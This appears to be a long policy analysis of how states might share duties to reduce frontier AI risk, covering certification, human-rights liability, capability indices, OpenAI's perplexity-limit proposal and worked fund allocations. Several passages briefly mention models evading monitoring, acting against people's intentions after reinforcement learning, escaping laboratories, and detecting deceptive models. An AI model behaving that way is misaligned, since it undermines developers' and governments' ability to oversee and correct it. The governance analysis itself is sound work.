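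*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposed a more ambitious scheme. A new international organisation would certify countries, not companies, after checking whether each government's oversight of civilian AI met agreed standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries. The United States applies a partly similar rule in aviation. It stops airlines from opening new US routes if their home country's safety oversight falls below international standards.

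Certification could cover the laboratory work that the EU's Act exempts. If the standards required governments to inspect models before release, the United States would have to inspect its developers' internal tests to keep its access to foreign markets. Switzerland would then have some influence, through its customers, over models that had not yet been offered to them.

It would be difficult to enforce, though. Engineers now use AI to write software and design products of every kind, so a customs officer would have to find out whether a German car contained a part designed with an uncertified model. The EU's carbon border charge avoids much of this difficulty by covering only six categories of products.

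The threat might not be credible either. If the United States failed certification, Swiss hospitals and banks would lose the services they use most, while American companies would lose a very small market. The scheme needs several large markets to act together, and two of the largest, the United States and China, are also the main hosts.

More than three years later, governments have not created the organisation or agreed on its standards. The EU's AI Act is the closest equivalent in force, but its requirements cover developers and their models, not how well developers' home governments supervise them.

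### A Swiss resident harmed by a foreign model

Suppose a waterworks in Basel lets an American AI model adjust the chemicals in the city's drinking water. The model makes an error and a resident falls seriously ill. She complains to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland failed to protect her.

She would first have to make sure that her complaint covered imported AI. A complaint in general terms was enough for the women in the climate case, but it might not be enough for her, so she should tell the Swiss courts from the beginning that the authorities neglected the dangers of foreign models. She would be better placed than the four individual women whose complaints the Court rejected, because she could show a specific illness with a specific cause.

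Jurisdiction should not be an obstacle, since she lives in Switzerland and fell ill there. The claim would depend on whether Switzerland is responsible, a question the Court left open for imported goods. If she argued only that Swiss customers had helped pay for the model, she would probably lose, because the developer would almost certainly have built it without them.

She would do better to identify a precaution that Switzerland neglected. Suppose the EU had made the developer fix the fault before selling the model there, while Switzerland had allowed its waterworks to use the unfixed version. The EU's rule would be good evidence that a reasonable measure was available and had a real prospect of preventing the harm. The Swiss government could reply that it had a wide choice of means, or that nobody could have known about the fault at the time, though the claim of ignorance would be weak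 if European regulators had already published a warning.

The result could be different if the waterworks had not used AI and criminals in another country had attacked it with the same model. Conditions on sales in Switzerland would not have stopped them, because they could have bought or downloaded the model elsewhere. Her claim would then depend on whether the authorities should have required manual controls and an alarm at the waterworks. Switzerland could owe her those precautions even if nobody in the country used AI.

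## Sharing duties by capability

In paragraph 442 of the Swiss climate judgment, the European Court of Human Rights tied what each state must do to "the State's own capabilities". A climate lawyer would take this to mean money, technology and administrative skill, but someone who works on AI might think of what a country's models can do. A rule that shared AI duties by capability could therefore base them on a state's AI capability share, which is the part of the world's most capable AI that developers in that state build or control. It could instead base them on the state's capacity to act, meaning its money, expertise and legal leverage for reducing risk.

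The Court meant capacity to act, since it was applying the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to what Switzerland could do about emissions. A lawyer could not use the paragraph to argue that the United States owes more because its models are stronger. The choice of meaning greatly affects Switzerland, which has no model near the frontier but is one of the richest countries. No court has applied either meaning to AI, so both versions of the criterion rest on analogy.

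### How an index scores AI models

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. One benchmark is not much use for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so it can score a model that has taken only some of the tests, as the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. In its basic form:

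expected result on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty)))

A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half of it right. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should get about 73 per cent right, and a model with a capability of 170 about 88 per cent.

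The scores are estimates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, but its true score could plausibly be from about 152 to 158, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If a treaty set a threshold of 155, nobody could be sure whether the model was above it. Companies can also keep their own versions of the index. Anthropic's includes many internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a related set of notes, *Epoch AI*.

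### Turning scores into shares

The index has an arbitrary zero point, like the Celsius scale, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as a model at 80. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* goes further, arguing that benchmarks may show only which model is better. A small difference in score could reflect a large difference in real ability, or vice versa.

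This makes it hard to calculate a state's share. Suppose Country A has three models, which score 172, 168 and 165, and Country B has five, which score 164, 163, 163, 162 and 161:

| Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best model in the world counts | 100% | 0% |
| Each country's best score, as a part of the two added together | 51% | 49% |
| Number of models above 160 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
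| Points above 160, added up over all models | 66% | 34% |

The rule that adds the two best scores is the least defensible because its result depends on where the index starts. If the zero point had been set 150 points higher, the same two models would have scored 22 and 14, and Country A's share would have been 61 per cent. Counting models above a bar avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, but the result depends on where the bar is set. With a bar at 164.5, Country A would bear the whole duty. Governments would also have to decide whether a company that sells one model in five sizes has one model or five.

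The best rule depends on which danger the duty is meant to reduce. If the worry is that developers will lose control of a system more capable than any before it, the state with the best model should do the most to reduce the risk. If the worry is misuse, a model much less capable than the best one can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

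### Which states have the strongest models

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the index with 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Three weeks earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had shared the top spot. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were close behind at 166. American companies own all five models, so the United States would have the whole duty whether only the best model counted or all five did.

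Britain could change these shares by claiming Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI names the United Kingdom in its country entry for Gemini 3 Pro. If Gemini 4 Argon also counted as British, Britain would have 20 per cent of the five models and the United States 80 per cent. No company from continental Europe made any of the five.

China's position is harder to establish. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at about 3 per cent in October, the smallest on record. A month later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

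Epoch AI's index gives a rough way to convert between percentages and months. Scores rose 20 points in the year between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2. At that pace, nine months equals 15 points, or about 9 per cent of the top score, while a gap of 3 per cent corresponds to only about three months. The nine-month and 3 per cent estimates therefore disagree, unless China Daily's percentage comes from a very different scale. In cybersecurity, the best downloadable model scores about the same as the best closed models of six or seven months ago, according to Mantell and Stewart. That lag falls between the two estimates, but it covers only one skill.

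China has no duty if only the best model counts, but it could have a larger duty than the United States if the capability threshold is low. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones, which makes China look much like Country B.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They describe the limits as a way to keep people in charge while companies go on building smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

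Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Developers take some text that the model has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that really did come next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave every correct token a probability of 25 per cent, its loss would be about 1.39 and its perplexity 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

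OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's figures. Under his plan, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could adequately understand and monitor what their models do.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power as a basis for limits. It reflects much of the progress in training efficiency that a limit on operations misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a comment making this point by an employee of the evaluation organisation METR, who was speaking personally.

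Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That description is fair so far, but a rule that made developers prove their safeguards before each step would constrain them if somebody enforced it.

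### Why a limit on perplexity would miss so much

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's figures, publishes Anthropic's own and offers to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first is that developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has only learned to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. The loss figure leaves out everything the model gains at that stage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which are OpenAI models that Anthropic scored on its internal index:

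| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss, despite a 22-point difference in capability. Thezvi observes that, in OpenAI's figures, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

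Kaplan's second objection is that a company could get round the limit very easily, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. His third is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track what models can do after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

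Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but readers can check most of his argument against OpenAI's own models.

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A company could still respect a limit set relative to its own earlier models, but governments could not add OpenAI's figure to Anthropic's to get an American total, or compare that total with China's.

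Tying a state's share to any score would also give the host state a reason to prefer low scores. It could keep them low without cheating, by not paying for difficult tests or by accepting a company's word that a model was weaker than it looked.

Scores would work better as a trigger for the duty to supervise. Once a model passed a threshold on any one of several measures, its host state would have to inspect the developer and check its safeguards. To avoid inspection, a company would have to fake a low score on every measure. Governments would need to know only whether a model was above a threshold, not how many times more capable it was than another. The trigger would not help states divide a bill, and capacity to act is a more promising basis for doing that.

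### Ability to pay

Henry Shue argued in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999) that when several parties must contribute to a common task, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. He also thought that richer parties should give a larger percentage of their resources, because a tenth of a poor country's income may pay for food and medicine, while a tenth of a rich country's pays largely for comforts. In his view, people who do not have enough for a decent life should not have to contribute at all.

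The choice between a flat and a rising rate matters most for China. The six states in the table below had a combined national income of about $57 trillion in 2025. If they shared a bill in proportion to income, China would pay about 34 per cent and Switzerland 1.8 per cent. Exempting the first $10,000 of income per person would lower China's share to about 14 per cent and raise Switzerland's to 2.4 per cent. The exemption uses national averages, so it lowers China's share even though some of its citizens are billionaires.

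The obvious objection to dividing costs by ability to pay is that states would pay for a danger they did not create. If the six states split the imaginary $90 million detection programme in proportion to income, each Swiss resident would pay about 17 cents and each American about 14, although American companies build the models.

Simon Caney takes this objection seriously. In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010), he would first charge polluters, as long as this did not push them into poverty, and divide only the remaining costs by ability to pay. Among the rich, he would ask more of those whose wealth came from unjust or climate-endangering activity. He thinks the others must still help because they can afford to and other people's basic rights are at stake. He does not see this as punishment, and compares it to the duty of a passer-by who can easily rescue a drowning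 child.

Caney's order seems right for AI, but fewer costs would need to be shared by ability to pay than in climate policy. Unlike many past emitters, most of the companies that build frontier models still exist, have a lot of money and know about the dangers. Their host states could charge them for inspections and testing, and Switzerland should not have to pay for these merely because it is rich. Ability to pay is a better way to share costs that no developer can fairly bear alone, such as basic safety research or protection against a downloadable model whose maker has gone bankrupt.

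### How prepared 24 countries are

Money is only part of a state's capacity to act. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with risks from frontier AI. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors included Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent.

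The researchers used public information up to 31 August 2026. They looked at six areas, which they divided into 22 indicators and then into 130 specific checks, such as whether a law requires companies to report incidents or whether the government has a dedicated budget. They placed each country in a tier on each indicator, and the top two tiers mean that it has relatively stable arrangements:

| Area | Assessments in the top two tiers |
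|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability, including for agents and open models | 27% |

Countries are better at writing rules than at carrying them out. Sixteen of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, and more than half had them for laws and for dedicated regulators. Only seven had them for resources and the ability to implement policy, six for reporting incidents and near misses, and five for controlling how companies deploy models. A government would need these powers to stop a dangerous model or learn from an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

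The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall than the other 11. But the upper-middle-income countries did no better than the three poorer ones, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so income is an imperfect guide to readiness. Three countries are too few to conclude much about poorer states in general.

The study is a useful list of what governments lack, but it would be a poor basis for dividing duties. The researchers warn against using it to rank countries. The study leaves out military AI and favors governments that publish a lot. Some checks also count what companies do, including safety test results for specific models and published transparency reports. Countries with AI developers have more chances to do well on these checks, so the results partly reflect a country's share of AI capability as well as its capacity to act. The sample includes the United States, China, the United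 Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, but not the Netherlands or Switzerland.

### What governments spend on expertise

Several governments have set up public institutes that test frontier models, and their budgets are a more direct measure of expertise. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute £100 million (about $127 million) in 2023. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the 2024 financial year. The British money was for more than one year, but even if it were spread over four, Britain would have spent about three times as much a year as the United States, from an economy roughly an eighth of the size.

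These figures are old, and they understate American expertise, because the institute can call on national laboratories and other agencies. China's counterpart, which began in 2025, is a network of existing universities and institutes, so its budget would be hard to separate from theirs. The Netherlands relies partly on the European Union's AI Office, which had more than 125 staff in 2025 but serves all 27 member states.

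National income is the only measure of capacity here that covers all six states in the same way. The table compares it with the two ways of counting leading models:

| State | AI capability share, best model only | AI capability share, five leading models with Gemini as British | Share of world income, 2025 | Readiness study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | 80% | 26% | Included |
| China | 0% | 0% | 17% | Included |
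| United Kingdom | 0% | 20% | 3.4% | Included |
| Netherlands | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | Not included |
| United Arab Emirates | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | Included |
| Switzerland | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | Not included |

The five models come from two Epoch AI newsletters and are not a complete list of strong models, so a lower threshold would give China a share and might give other states one too. The income shares are rounded from International Monetary Fund estimates.

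### Whether expertise should raise a state's duty

A rule that asks more of states with good safety institutes, because their experts can find dangers that others would miss, could discourage governments from hiring those experts. Shue considered a similar worry about wealth, that people would have less reason to become rich if the rich had to contribute at a higher rate. No country is likely to stay poor to avoid a modest bill for AI safety. But a safety institute costs its own government money while much of the benefit goes to other countries, so even a small penalty could persuade a government not to fund one.

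Suppose two countries with equal incomes have to pay for the $90 million detection programme. One employs 200 AI safety experts and the other 50. If they divided the bill by number of experts, the first would pay $72 million and the second $18 million, so the first would be penalised for having hired more. If they divided it by income, each would pay $45 million.

The governments could also give credit for work already done. If the first country's institute spends $20 million on tests that both countries rely on, the total cost is $110 million and each owes $55 million. The first country has already paid $20 million, so it owes $35 million more. The country with more experts could still do most of the testing, and the other could pay for part of it. The governments would have to agree on which spending helps other countries, or each would be tempted to relabel its ordinary research as safety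 work.

Human rights law links duty to expertise in one respect. The European Court of Human Rights considers what the authorities knew or ought to have known, so a government whose experts have found a serious flaw in a model has to act on that finding. This could give governments a reason to avoid looking for flaws, but a country as rich as Switzerland would struggle to argue that it lacked the money to investigate.

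## Combining the criteria: a worked allocation across six states

No single criterion suits every duty a state might have to reduce AI risk. States could use a different criterion for each kind of duty, or average several when they share a cost. No court or treaty has divided these duties among states, so any such division is an illustration by analogy with climate policy. The division also depends on whether the risks from different states add up, as tonnes of carbon dioxide do.

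### Does AI risk add up?

Suppose developers in three states could each cause a global catastrophe this year. The chance is 2 per cent in State A, 1 per cent in State B and 0.1 per cent in State C. These numbers are invented. If the risks are independent, so that an accident in one state makes an accident in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

total risk = 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 3.1%

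| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| State A halves its risk | 2.1% |
| State B halves its risk | 2.6% |
| State C halves its risk | 3.0% |

Adding small independent risks gives nearly the right total. Here the sum is 3.1 per cent, while the exact chance of at least one accident in a year is 3.08 per cent. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts the rare years in which two states have an accident. With large risks the sum is far too high. If two states each have a 50 per cent chance of an accident, the sum is 100 per cent, but the chance of at least one accident is 75 per cent.

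In this simple case, governments could set a risk budget. If they wanted a total of 1 per cent and cut every state's risk in the same proportion, A would keep about 0.65 per cent, B 0.32 and C 0.03. This approach, known as grandfathering, would give the most dangerous state the largest allowance. Equal allowances of 0.33 per cent would let C become three times as dangerous as it is now. Both results look wrong because a country does not need to run a risk that it could cheaply remove, whereas it may need to burn fuel to heat its homes. Nobody can measure these probabilities well enough to enforce such a budget.

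The assumption of independence can also fail. Suppose strict rules in A drive half of its AI work to C, where weak oversight makes the same work twice as dangerous. A's risk halves to 1 per cent, but C's rises from 0.1 to 2.1 per cent, and the total rises to about 4.0 per cent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that institutions that favour stronger safeguards may fear losing ground to faster-moving ones. It argues that countries do not need identical rules but should watch for gaps that open when companies develop a system in one country and people use it in another.

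Accidents in different states can also share a cause. Developers use similar training methods, so a flaw in a popular safety technique could affect all of them. In the extreme case, B and C have accidents only when A does, and the total risk is 2 per cent instead of 3.1. B could then eliminate its own risk without making the world safer. But researchers who found and fixed the common flaw would reduce the risk in all three states, whichever government paid them.

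The arithmetic changes again if the danger comes from theft. A thief needs only one copy of a dangerous model and will look for the least protected one. Suppose the chance of a successful theft is 1 in 1,000 in A and in B, but 1 in 5 in C. The chance of at least one theft is then about 20.2 per cent. If A and B both halve their risk, it falls to 20.1 per cent. If C instead cuts its risk to 1 in 1,000, it falls to 0.3 per cent.

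### Efforts that add up and efforts that do not

Economists have studied this problem for public goods, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped provide them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good can depend on the sum of all contributions, on only the smallest, or on only the largest. He imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each citizen builds a dike on their own land. The sea comes in wherever the dike is lowest, so a high dike doesn't protect anyone if the one next to it is low.

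Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applied a similar distinction to problems that states share, including climate change, polio and asteroids. Suppose three states make efforts of 6, 3 and 1:

| How efforts combine | Result | Whose extra effort helps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 10 | Any state's | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| The weakest decides | 1 | Only that of the state at 1 | Eradicating polio, which can spread again from one country |
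| The strongest decides | 6 | That of the state at 6, or of one that overtakes it | Deflecting an asteroid |

States are tempted to free ride, or enjoy a benefit without contributing, to different degrees in each case. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer expected the least free riding where the weakest effort decides the outcome and the most where one strong effort is enough. Their experiments, in which participants chose in turn, strongly confirmed this. Someone who neglects a dike floods their own house too, but someone who leaves a neighbour to deflect an asteroid may well be protected anyway.

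The result is less reassuring for AI than for dikes, because a government that doubts the danger, or expects to profit from being first, may not think its own safeguards are too weak.

### Which duty suits which criterion

The three kinds of duty a state might have are to control a danger at its source, to accept a limit on an activity and to pay for common work. States whose people use AI can also set conditions for selling it there. The efforts combine differently in each case, so the duties call for different criteria:

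| Duty | How states' efforts combine | Who should owe it |
|---|---|---|
| Control at source | The weakest decides | Every host state, in full |
| Limits on activity | They roughly add up, above some level of danger | States in proportion to compute, for systems above an AI capability threshold |
| Common costs | Payments add up, though one research success may be enough | States in proportion to capacity to act |
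| Market conditions | One large market may be enough, or several smaller ones together | States where people use the models |

States should not split control at source into percentages. If the United States supervised its laboratories well and another host did not, a model could still be stolen or escape from the poorly supervised laboratories. Each host therefore owes the whole duty for the developers on its territory, which fits the duty to license and supervise that Druzin and colleagues propose.

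A country with one frontier laboratory could object that its own taxpayers fund the inspectors while customers and investors all over the world profit from the laboratory. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a similar objection to the Paris Convention, a treaty that makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable for compensation after an accident even if others contributed to it. Germany and Austria contested this approach during the drafting, out of concern that an operator cannot bear the whole risk and that the rule puts efficiency ahead of justice.

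This is a good argument about who should pay, but it does not change who has to inspect. A host can charge developers for supervision, and if the host is poor, richer states have a selfish reason to help, much as they do to pay for polio vaccination abroad. The harder problem is a host that could supervise its developers but prefers not to. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites competition between states as one reason for treaties rather than domestic rules alone. Hosts would also need a common minimum standard. The Vienna Convention, another nuclear treaty, lets each state set its own ceiling on liability, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* uses it to show how differences in resources can cause tension over who is responsible for what.

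Limits on activity are closest to a carbon budget. If each large training run adds to the chance of an accident, states can cap the total. Compute is a reasonable measure of how much each state has to give up. An AI capability threshold would exempt weather forecasting and other harmless uses.

But a duty in proportion to compute is less demanding on the leading states than it sounds. If states agreed to cut the world's AI compute by a tenth, each in proportion to what it has, the United States would make about 72 per cent of the cuts and still have about 72 per cent of what was left, which is grandfathering again. Equal shares per person would instead entitle Switzerland to 0.11 per cent of the permitted compute, about five times the share it is known to have, and would entitle India to far more. Poorer states are likely to argue for larger shares, and a ceiling that froze current ones would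 have little chance of their support. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told a summit on AI safety there in November 2026 that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The best compromise may be to apply the same absolute limit to the most dangerous training runs everywhere, and to let states with little compute catch up below it.

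Common costs are best divided by capacity to act. One good method for detecting a deceptive model could protect every country, so each government has a reason to wait for another to pay for the research. An agreed scale of payments is most useful in this situation. An opponent could reply that if one strong contributor is enough, the United States will probably do the work anyway, because it has the money, the experts and the most to lose. A Swiss contribution would then subsidise the country that leads in AI. This objection is partly right, and it gives smaller states a reason to attach conditions to their money. They could insist that researchers publish their methods, or that inspectors from several countries can use them.

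Setting market conditions is a job for the states where people use AI, because they control what companies may sell there. How much each state's rules add is uncertain, because it depends on how developers respond. If a developer responds to EU rules by changing its model for every customer, those rules protect users in every state and a separate Swiss rule adds nothing. If the developer sells a weaker version wherever the law allows it, each state has to protect its own residents. Switzerland cannot know in advance which a company will do, so it is safer to have the rule. The serious limitation is that market conditions do not reach a model that its developer never releases, so every state depends on the host state to reduce the danger from such models.

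### The six states side by side

The table shows the figures for each criterion. All are shares of the world total, except that the developer column also gives the number of notable models from 2025 and the AI capability column covers only five leading models.

| State | Developers | Compute, by location | Use, by number of users | AI capability share, with Gemini as British | Capacity to act, by national income |
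|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 models (53%) | 72% | 7% | 80% | 26% |
| China | 30 models (32%) | About 10% | 15% | 0% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 1 model (1%) | Unknown, probably under 5% | 1.8% | 20% | 3.4% |
| Netherlands | 0 (inferred) | Unknown, probably under 5% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | Unknown | Unknown, under 18% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Switzerland | 0 (inferred) | At least 0.02% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.9% |

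The figures for compute in the smaller states and for users in China are the least certain. The two British entries also contradict each other, because Google DeepMind's work appears as American in the developer column and as British in the AI capability column. A treaty would have to assign that work to one country.

### Dividing $1 billion a year

Suppose the six states set up a fund of $1 billion a year for safety research, shared testing and emergency planning, and no other state pays. Each state's payment is then:

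payment = $1 billion × (state's share ÷ combined share of the six states)

By income, for example, Switzerland has 0.9 of the six states' combined 48.9 per cent, so it pays about $18 million.

Counting an unknown share as zero would give governments a reason to publish nothing, so the compute column below assumes 2 per cent for the United Kingdom, 1 per cent for the Netherlands and 2 per cent for the United Arab Emirates. These figures are placeholders, not estimates. For Switzerland, the column uses the known minimum of 0.02 per cent. The developer column, however, assumes that the United Arab Emirates produced no notable models, which may be wrong. An asterisk marks each payment based directly on one of these assumptions, though they also slightly affect the other payments in the same column. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

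| State | Developers | Compute | Use | AI capability | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 617 | 827 | 278 | 800 | 532 |
| China | 370 | 115 | 595 | 0 | 348 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 23* | 71 | 200 | 70 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 11* | 20 | 0 | 22 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0* | 23* | 28 | 0 | 10 |
| Switzerland | 0 | 0.2* | 8 | 0 | 18 |

Depending on the criterion, China pays between nothing and $595 million, and Switzerland pays between nothing and $18 million. Switzerland's bill is highest under the capacity criterion, which fits common costs best.

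Negotiators would probably mix the criteria. One defensible mix gives capacity half the weight, because the fund pays for common work. Developers and compute get 20 per cent each because they have some connection with where the danger arises, and use gets 10 per cent because people benefit from using AI. AI capability gets no weight because it largely counts the same laboratories as the developer column. Switzerland would then pay about $10 million, the sum of half its payment by capacity, a fifth of its payments by developers and by compute, and a tenth of its payment by use.

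The next table shows this mix and three others. In each of the other three, capacity swaps weights with a different criterion, which then counts for half. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and all depend partly on the placeholders.

| State | Half by capacity | Half by developers | Half by compute | Half by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 608 | 671 | 481 |
| China | 330 | 337 | 261 | 429 |
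| United Kingdom | 49 | 32 | 35 | 50 |
| Netherlands | 16 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| United Arab Emirates | 12 | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| Switzerland | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The United States pays least when use has the most weight, and China pays least when compute has the most weight. The other four states would all prefer to give developers the most weight, because they have hardly any. Each government could defend its preferred mix on principle, but the others would notice that it also saved that government money. Giving capacity the most weight is not the cheapest option for any state, but it is the second cheapest for both the United States and China. That might help the six states agree, because those two together pay more than 90 per cent of the total in every version.

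Disputes about data could matter as much as disputes about principle. If the fund were divided by compute, the United Arab Emirates' payment would rise from $23 million to $105 million if it had 10 per cent of the world's compute instead of the assumed 2. In a division by developers, counting Google's 12 notable models as British instead of American would raise Britain's payment from $12 million to $160 million. In a division by use, China would pay about $870 million based on its official count of more than 700 million users. Averaging the criteria reduces these jumps but does not remove them. In the mix led by capacity, the larger Emirati share of compute would still more than double the country's payment, from $12 million to $29 million.

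The mix of criteria divides only money. The United States could pay its $583 million on time every year and still breach its duty as a host if nobody inspected its laboratories.

### Scales that states already use

States have long shared the costs of international organisations by formula. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets each member's share of the regular budget for 2025 to 2027. It starts from national income, averaged over three and six years, and adjusts for debt. A country whose income per person is below the world average also gets a discount equal to 80 per cent of the percentage gap, so a country 40 per cent below the average has 32 per cent of its income excluded. No country pays more than 22 per cent of the budget or less than 0.001 per cent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent.

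Applied to the imaginary fund, the UN scale gives a different result from income alone:

| State | UN share, 2025 to 2027 | Payment on the UN scale ($ million) | Payment by income ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | 450 | 532 |
| China | 20.004% | 409 | 348 |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | 82 | 70 |
| Netherlands | 1.298% | 27 | 22 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.574% | 12 | 10 |
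| Switzerland | 1.029% | 21 | 18 |

The United States pays less because of the 22 per cent ceiling, and the other five states make up the difference. A ceiling makes some sense for an organisation that does not want to depend too heavily on one member. It is harder to justify for AI safety, because it limits what the country with the most frontier developers pays.

The scale's main advantage is that it already exists, and other treaties borrow it so that their members do not have to negotiate a new formula each time. For instance, the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) updated its members' contributions when the General Assembly adopted the new figures.

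The funding of UN peacekeeping is a closer model for a mixed criterion. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay more than their ordinary share because of their special responsibility for peace and security. For the observer force in the Golan Heights, the United Nations (2026) charged China about 23.8 per cent and Britain 4.7 per cent, both about 19 per cent above their regular rates. The American share rises in the same proportion, to about 26.1 per cent. An AI fund could start from the UN scale and add a surcharge for states that host frontier developers. This would be much simpler than weighting four criteria. Governments would have to agree on a list of hosts and one percentage, and small states' payments would no longer depend on guesses about their data centres.

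An agreed scale doesn't guarantee payment. The UN puts American arrears at about $4 billion, but in August 2026 the US government told Congress it planned to pay only $725 million, according to GZERO Media (2026). If the United States withheld its whole contribution under the mix led by capacity, the other five would have to pay 2.4 times their shares to keep the AI fund at $1 billion, assuming they had any duty to cover the shortfall.

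### Recent proposals for AI

No government or international body appears to have proposed a formula for dividing AI safety duties among states. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes closest. It recommends a "differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism" that would assign obligations according to a country's level of development, technological capacity and existing governance. It cites as models the climate treaties' principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and the special treatment of developing countries in world trade law. The mechanism is meant to relieve countries that face heavy compliance costs but have little influence over the rules. The recommendation attaches no weights or percentages to its criteria, so it can't yet be used to calculate Switzerland's share.

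The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, has a softer version of the same idea. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that governments are to carry it out while "taking into account different national realities, capacities, and levels of development". They are also to respect national policies and priorities. A government could therefore cite its circumstances as a reason to do less, but nobody could use the compact to show that a rich country had to do more.

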